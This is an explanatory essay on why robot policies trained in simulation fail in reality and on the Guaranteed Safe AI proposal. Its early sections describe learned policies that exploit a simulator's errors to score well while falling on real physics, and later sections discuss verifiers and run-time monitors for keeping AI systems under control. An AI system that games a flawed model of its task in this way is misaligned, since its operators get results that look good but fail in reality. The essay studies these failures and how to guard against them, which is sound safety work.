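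The best measurements of exploitation come from a simulator without physical equations. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines neural networks that learned from recordings to predict the motion of the legged robot ANYmal D. The rebuilt networks were accurate on held-out recordings, but none of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall. For policies trained in some of these networks, the networks predicted falls in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes. When actual physics replaced the networks' predictions, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. In the networks' predictions, these policies' states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original researchers' policy. The policies had moved into regions where the networks' errors favoured them. A physics engine has equations for falling and would not make this mistake,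 so these results are weak evidence of how often policies exploit physics engines.

Many policies do transfer. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025) describes a five-fingered hand that grips with a commanded force and rotates objects, using policies trained entirely in simulation. The researchers modelled the play in the gears and how a motor's available torque falls with speed, and varied both during training.

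Some failures also have little to do with the simulator. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, taught a two-armed robot to rotate a box by imitating simulated examples. When the examples varied only in the objects' positions, the policy succeeded 38 per cent of the time in simulation and 35 per cent on the robot, so the gap between simulation and reality cannot have been its main problem. Adding simulated examples of recovering from disturbances raised the rates to 93 and 82 per cent.

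### Randomizing the simulator

Domain randomization means training one policy in many versions of a simulator, each with different constants, delays or noise. A behaviour that depends on one wrong value scores badly in most versions. In experiments by Muratore and colleagues, policies trained this way transferred to the real machines in most cases without further training.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) also gives the method some theoretical support. It compares a policy trained across a set of simulators with the best possible policy for the real environment. If the set is finite or satisfies a smoothness condition, the gap in total score grows more slowly than the length of the task, so the average gap per step approaches zero in long tasks. The proof assumes that the set includes the real environment. Muratore and colleagues make a similar assumption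 when they estimate how well a policy will transfer, and they acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that it holds for a real machine.

The assumption fails for the sliding block because the real block's friction drops above 2 m/s, and no version of the simulator includes that drop. Suppose an optimizer draws μ uniformly from 0.25 to 0.35 and maximizes the average distance, counting a fall as zero. It chooses 2.215 m/s, the same speed as the worst-case calculation, and the real block falls.

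A much wider range of μ makes the launch safe but slower than necessary. If μ ranges from 0.05 to 0.35, the worst-case optimum is 0.99 m/s, and the real block slides only 0.20 m. Maximizing the average gives 1.59 m/s and a real slide of 0.52 m, but the block falls in 26 per cent of the simulated cases. Randomization therefore protects against the worst case only if the optimizer is scored on the worst case.

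Robot designers have run into the same drawback. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two-legged robots as showing that excessive randomization makes policies too cautious. It reports that teams now prefer to measure the robot carefully, but argues that a very realistic simulator can make learning harder. If a robot doubles in size, the stiffness it needs in its joint control grows about 16-fold, while the torque of its motors grows only 8-fold. The random movements of early training then keep hitting the torque limits, so the policy learns slowly.

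Morgenstein and colleagues trained the humanoid robot Apollo in two stages. The first used a simulator that left out joint friction, delay and torque limits. They then trained a second policy to imitate the resulting motion in a simulator they had checked against the hardware, and it worked on the real robot without further training. They report no success rates, but the first simulator's omissions could do little harm, because the policy used on the robot had to succeed in a simulator that included the missing physics.

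### Staying near the data, and adding more

Another remedy is to penalize an optimizer for leaving the tested conditions. Suppose the tests of the sliding block stopped at 2 m/s. A strict limit at that speed gives a safe slide of 0.815 m. A penalty proportional to the excess speed must outweigh the extra distance the model predicts. Going from 2 to 2.215 m/s adds 0.185 m to the predicted slide, so any penalty below about 0.86 m for each extra metre per second leaves the optimizer at 2.215 m/s. The designer has to set the penalty without knowing how wrong the model is outside the tested range.

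*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* supports the idea indirectly. A policy trained in the original researchers' released network strayed 1.9 times as far from the data as their own policy did, while the policies that always fell strayed at least 6.6 times as far. Distance from the data was a warning sign, but the comparison does not show that penalizing it would have prevented the falls.

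Kim and colleagues tested something close to such a penalty. They recorded one real insertion, adjusted the shapes in the simulator until it reproduced the recorded motion better, and rewarded the policy for making the same contacts in the same order. They also removed each part in turn:

| Simulated shapes | Reward | Real insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted to the recording | Recorded contacts | 16 of 20 |
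| Adjusted to the recording | Designed by hand | 10 of 20 |
| Not adjusted | Recorded contacts | 4 of 20 |
| Not adjusted | Designed by hand | 6 of 20 |

Keeping the policy close to the recorded contacts helped only after the simulator was made more accurate. With the original shapes it made no clear difference, since 4 and 6 successes out of 20 could easily differ by chance. The adjusted simulator was still far from exact. When it replayed the recording, the block's average position error was 9.1 mm, down from 13.1 mm, yet the policy could fit a block into a hole only 2 mm wider than the block.

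Real data can also correct the policy directly. Li and colleagues had randomized the objects' properties, the controller's settings and the noise, but their hand managed only 7 of 50 flips. A person then guided individual fingers during real attempts while the old policy controlled the others. A new policy trained on these attempts succeeded in 43 of 50 flips, and average progress on the screwdriver task rose from 26 to 95 per cent. For one of the flipped objects, the person gave 2.4 minutes of guidance in total across 30 successful attempts. Part of the gain came from touch sensors, which the old policy did not use. In a smaller test, training on the corrected motions alone, without touch sensors or the methods that built force into the training targets, gave 4 successes in 10 attempts, compared with 9 for the full method.

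A third use of real data is to correct the randomization. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) trains a policy in simulation, measures its score on the real system, and uses that score to choose the next range of simulator constants. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, describes this as two nested optimizations, in which the inner search finds the best policy for a given range and the outer search finds the range whose policy does best in reality. Unlike in a fit to recordings, the simulator is evaluated only by the policies it produces. This method still cannot reproduce an effect that the simulator lacks under every choice of constants.

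The optimizer's curse also applies whenever engineers pick the best of several policies by their results on hardware. Suppose 10 policies each have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and each gets 10 trials. The best of the 10 records will average 7.4 successes. The engineers have to run new trials of the winning policy to learn its true success rate.

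## What a safety proof about a model may claim of the world

Hardware trials can estimate how often a policy succeeds, but they can't prove that it will never cause serious harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems in critical uses should come with a mathematical guarantee of safety. It argues that testing alone depends too heavily on conditions staying the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But that estimate may not hold if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

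The proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

An output can affect the world only after the verifier approves it, so nobody has to understand how the AI system produced it. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable with enough computation. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, it should allow for more than can actually happen, as a disturbance set does.

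### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last two columns of this table apply the distinction between numerical and model-form error to their scale.

| Level | World model | Numerical error | Model-form error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only hidden assumptions in the training data | Not addressed | Not addressed |
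| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| 2 | A learned source of many causal models, which people test against known scientific models | Not addressed | Reduced, if some of the models are close to reality |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Not addressed | Reduced, as far as the experts are right |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Covered, if the proof includes it | Covered, relative to those laws |
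| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | No equations to solve | No model to be wrong |

At Levels 1 to 3, a verifier can still use enclosures to control numerical error, but the world model itself does not ensure this. Level 5 suits only a narrow class of properties, those that hold whatever the world is like. For example, an engineer can prove that a program never commands a motor torque above 10 newton metres, because the claim concerns only the program's output. The same kind of proof cannot establish that the arm never hits somebody, because that depends on the world.

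A sound abstraction, which Level 4 requires, is a simpler model that allows a matching move for every move of the detailed system. For example, a detailed model might move a block forward by 2 to 3 cm per step, while a simpler model records only which 1 cm cell the block is in. A block in the cell between 40 and 41 cm can end up anywhere between 42 and 44 cm, so the simpler model is sound only if it allows moves to both cells in that range.

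Earlier examples of such proofs compared one engineering model with another. At Level 4, the detailed model is fundamental physics, which is extremely accurate for ordinary machines. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the effects of quantum gravity, for example, seem irrelevant to today's AI systems. They expect the computation to be immense and suggest building such models from modules, as scientists base the theory of fluids on molecules and the theory of molecules on atoms.

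They also acknowledge that perfect physics would not be enough, because many safety questions depend on initial conditions. The laws of physics don't determine whether a particular floor is wet. A Level 4 model would therefore replace much of the model-form error with uncertainty about the starting state, which somebody would still have to limit by measurement.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect models that engineers write by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, to reach Level 4 or 5. That seems too generous, because their definition of Level 4 requires a proof from physical laws. Even if several experts approved the drag-free equation for a falling ball, it would still be a Level 3 model and would predict the ball's motion incorrectly.

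### Allowing for a wrong model

The proposal includes a simple formula for the chance that the world model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε in each step, a policy with a safety proof for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a robot's controller acts 1,000 times a second and ε is one in a million. The formula guarantees a 94 per cent probability of safety over one minute but only 2.7 per cent over an hour. To guarantee 99.9 per cent over an hour, ε would have to be below about 3 in 10 billion. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the real robot, because the proof cannot supply it.

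Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want people to be able to audit the world model or monitor it during operation. Regulators and the public could examine the stated assumptions and reject any they find unacceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues would pair run-time monitors with a trustworthy backup system, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Operators could also approve a system for a limited time and require a new proof before it continues.

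### What the critics say

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs hold for systems of symbols and not for the physical world. His example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that its onboard software was free of certain faults, but that proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes to software about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so flawless software would have lowered that rate only to about 40 per cent.

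He also doubts that anyone can collect enough data for the most ambitious guarantees. One of the proposal's examples is an AI system that verifies that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a limit. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating the whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data.

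Even a correct proof may not apply to the machine a buyer receives. The buyer of a DNA synthesizer, for example, cannot easily tell whether its circuits match the ones in the proof, or whether somebody has added a back door. Dickson concludes that relying on such proofs would require intensive and continuous physical inspection.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used Python testing tool, argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to list the threats and ask directly why each one would or would not occur.

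### What the defenders reply

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that the guarantees concern a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model that only gives an upper bound of 50 degrees for a temperature can be correct even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. For the same reason, she says, a guarantee doesn't need complete data about the starting state.

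She applies this idea to viruses. To show that a virus cannot infect people, researchers could check every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells and confirm that no pair would let the virus in. They would not have to simulate a body. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but such mistakes are acceptable in a conservative bound. The bound would still depend on a complete list of surface proteins and an accurate model of how proteins interact.

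Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests a much narrower task in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the DNA sequences it considers safe, and the synthesizer would make nothing else. The proof would need to model only the machine and how somebody might tamper with it, not the human body. The board's judgement would replace the biological model, so the guarantee would fail mainly through the board's mistakes.

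In another reply, Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a British programme based on these ideas, points out that the proposal does not require a zero failure rate, because a specification can set a maximum probability of harm. This makes the claim more modest, but the probability still needs evidence from runs like the ones it covers.

Ammann also describes a design that avoids long predictions of what an advanced controller will do. Engineers prove that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the next few steps, rather than proving that the advanced controller is always safe. If that proof fails, the backup takes over. The backup still needs its own tested bound.

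Monitoring is useful when a guarantee depends on assumptions about the world, because a monitor can detect when some of them have failed. One commenter on her post objects that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but that would be true only if the guarantee were unconditional.

### How wide a domain allows a defensible bound

Both sides agree that a proof applies to a model, and that a correct bound on the real system would make the proof useful. They disagree about how wide a domain can be before nobody can justify such a bound.

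Dickson expects guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. He applies this to drones and self-driving cars as well as biology. Ammann thinks the approach suits areas that scientists understand well and that chaos does not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She does not recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do.

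That defence covers much less than the original proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include household robots that never harm people, a medical diagnosis system and an AI system that stabilizes the climate. A household robot has to deal with the individual human actions that Ammann considers a poor fit. The critics' case is therefore strong against the broadest examples but much weaker against a list of approved DNA sequences.

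The limit can be very close to the tested conditions, as it was for Tang and Althoff's model of a robot striking a board. Engineers can defend a bound if a physical law limits the effect, or if they have tested the same conditions and have reason to expect no others. If they widen the domain without such support, they must guess the bound or make it so large that they can no longer prove anything useful.

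Good performance does not establish an error bound. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in simulation. Its designers modeled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. She notes that this approximation has no certified error bound.

### A test in which the real rules were available

In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how well proofs about a learned model hold for the system it describes. Their AI agent explored unfamiliar computer games, wrote down the rules it inferred, and proved statements about them in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

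In one game, a block moves around a grid and casts spells to reach an exit before its budget runs out. Two levels were designed to be impossible, with budgets of 18 and 35 units when winning takes at least 19 and 36. Proving that a level is impossible resembles proving that a machine is safe, since both proofs show that no allowed sequence of actions leads to a certain outcome.

One way to prove this is to assign every state w a number V(w) that never exceeds the remaining cost of winning. The number must be zero or less at the goal, and every move from w to a new state w′ must satisfy

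V(w) ≤ cost of the move + V(w′)

Adding up these inequalities along any winning route shows that the route uses at least as much of the budget as the value of V at the start. If that value is 19 and the budget is 18, nobody can win.

The agent played each of two levels in three separate runs and produced a valid impossibility proof in all six. In two of the runs, however, the rules it had learned were wrong. In one, it put the minimum needed to win at 20 instead of 19 because its model lacked the rule that the block collects fuel by growing onto it. In the other, it put the minimum at 47 instead of 36 because it had attributed a failed shot to limited range when terrain had blocked it. Lean had ruled out mistakes in the deductions, so these errors came from the models. After the researchers told the agent only that it could win with less, it corrected both rules and proved new bounds.

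The researchers then checked the proofs against the game engine, the program that runs the game. They generated every move possible within the budget and tested whether each proof's conditions were met. Five of the six proofs also held for the real games. Two of the five used the corrected rules, and on the harder level the researchers also had to extend all three proofs to cover moves missing from the learned models.

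The sixth proof failed even though its answer of 19 was correct. Its model let the block collect fuel where the game did not, and it omitted a refund. The correct answer therefore did not show that the model's assumptions were true. Oreskes and colleagues had given the same warning about models of the Earth.

In a further experiment on auditing, the researchers put one false rule into an accurate model and asked the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 to find a case where the game contradicted that rule. On the easier level, Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 runs without a list of the rules that the proof used, and in 29 of 42 with the list. On the harder level, the list raised its successes only from 1 to 3 out of 21. Listing a proof's premises helps an auditor but does not ensure that the auditor will find the false one.

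The full check was possible because the game is finite and the researchers had its engine. An earlier search of the two levels had found 905,587 and 1,423,609 reachable configurations. The researchers could start the engine from any of them, try every action and get the exact result, which is the same every time.

Physical contact has none of these advantages. Describing the state of a single block moving in a vertical plane takes six numbers, three for its position and angle and three for its velocities. Testing every combination of 100 values for each would take a trillion trials, or about 32,000 years at one per second. The trials would still miss the states between the chosen values, where a tiny change in tilt can alter the outcome, as with the falling phone. Nobody can set or measure the starting state exactly, and the surfaces wear during the tests.

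### A guarantee for a robot arm

A valid guarantee for a physical machine has to be conditional. Suppose a robot arm must stay behind a guard line, and its controller brakes when a sensor shows that the tip is 40 mm from the line. The sensor can be wrong by up to 2 mm, so the real distance may be only 38 mm. The arm moves at up to 0.2 m/s, and the brakes take up to 0.05 seconds to act, then slow it by at least 1 m/s². If these limits hold, the arm travels at most 10 mm before braking and 20 mm while braking, so it stops at least 8 mm short of the line.

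The guarantee is that if all eight premises in the table are true, the tip of the arm will not cross the guard line during this shift.

| Premise | Who or what supports it | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The brakes slow the arm by at least 1 m/s² | Brake tests with the heaviest load and with worn brakes | At 0.5 m/s², the tip can cross by 12 mm |
| 2. The brakes act within 0.05 s | Timing tests of the sensor, software and brakes | At 0.1 s, the tip can cross by 2 mm |
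| 3. The arm never exceeds 0.2 m/s | A speed limiter and tests of it | At 0.25 m/s, the tip can cross by 6 mm |
| 4. The sensor is accurate to 2 mm | Regular calibration | With an error of 15 mm, the tip can cross by 5 mm |
| 5. The arm starts at rest, at least 50 mm from the line | A check before each start | The proof does not cover the motion |
| 6. The arm matches the one in the proof | Inspection of its parts, tool and software version | If the tool is 10 mm too long, the tip can cross by 2 mm |
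| 7. People stay on the other side of the line | The site's risk assessment and barriers | The arm can hit someone without crossing the line |
| 8. The calculation is correct | A validated solver or a proof checker | The arm may cross even if premises 1 to 6 are true |

Premises 1 to 6 belong to the world model, premise 7 to the safety specification and premise 8 to the verifier. Rigorous numerics supports only premise 8. For an arm with several joints, a validated integrator would replace the simple stopping formula, but the other seven premises would still need the same evidence.

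A monitor would detect weak brakes only once the arm used them, so a test stop at the start of each shift, far from the line, would give an earlier warning.

Engineers can also turn the guarantee into a probability. If the calculation is correct and each of the first six premises fails in at most one shift in 10,000, the arm stays behind the line in at least 99.94 per cent of shifts. Those failure rates have to come from tests of the current controller, and a newly optimized one would need fresh tests.

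### Where the main programme stands in 2026

The best-known attempt to build such guarantees is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally planned to demonstrate them on physical systems. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams funded for applications. One is developing safety specifications and test problems for AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.

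In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had cancelled a phase of its Safeguarded AI programme meant to develop specialized machine learning, because it expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), reports that £18 million moved from that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She adds that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verifier has become less likely.

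ARIA also dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects could run to their scheduled end, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Ammann has replaced David Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains a technical adviser. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

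ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, not to a failure to model physical systems. The change is therefore not evidence that such guarantees are impossible, but the programme will test them much less than it had planned. Energy grids and supply chains remain among its long-term goals. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the work of finding proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit.
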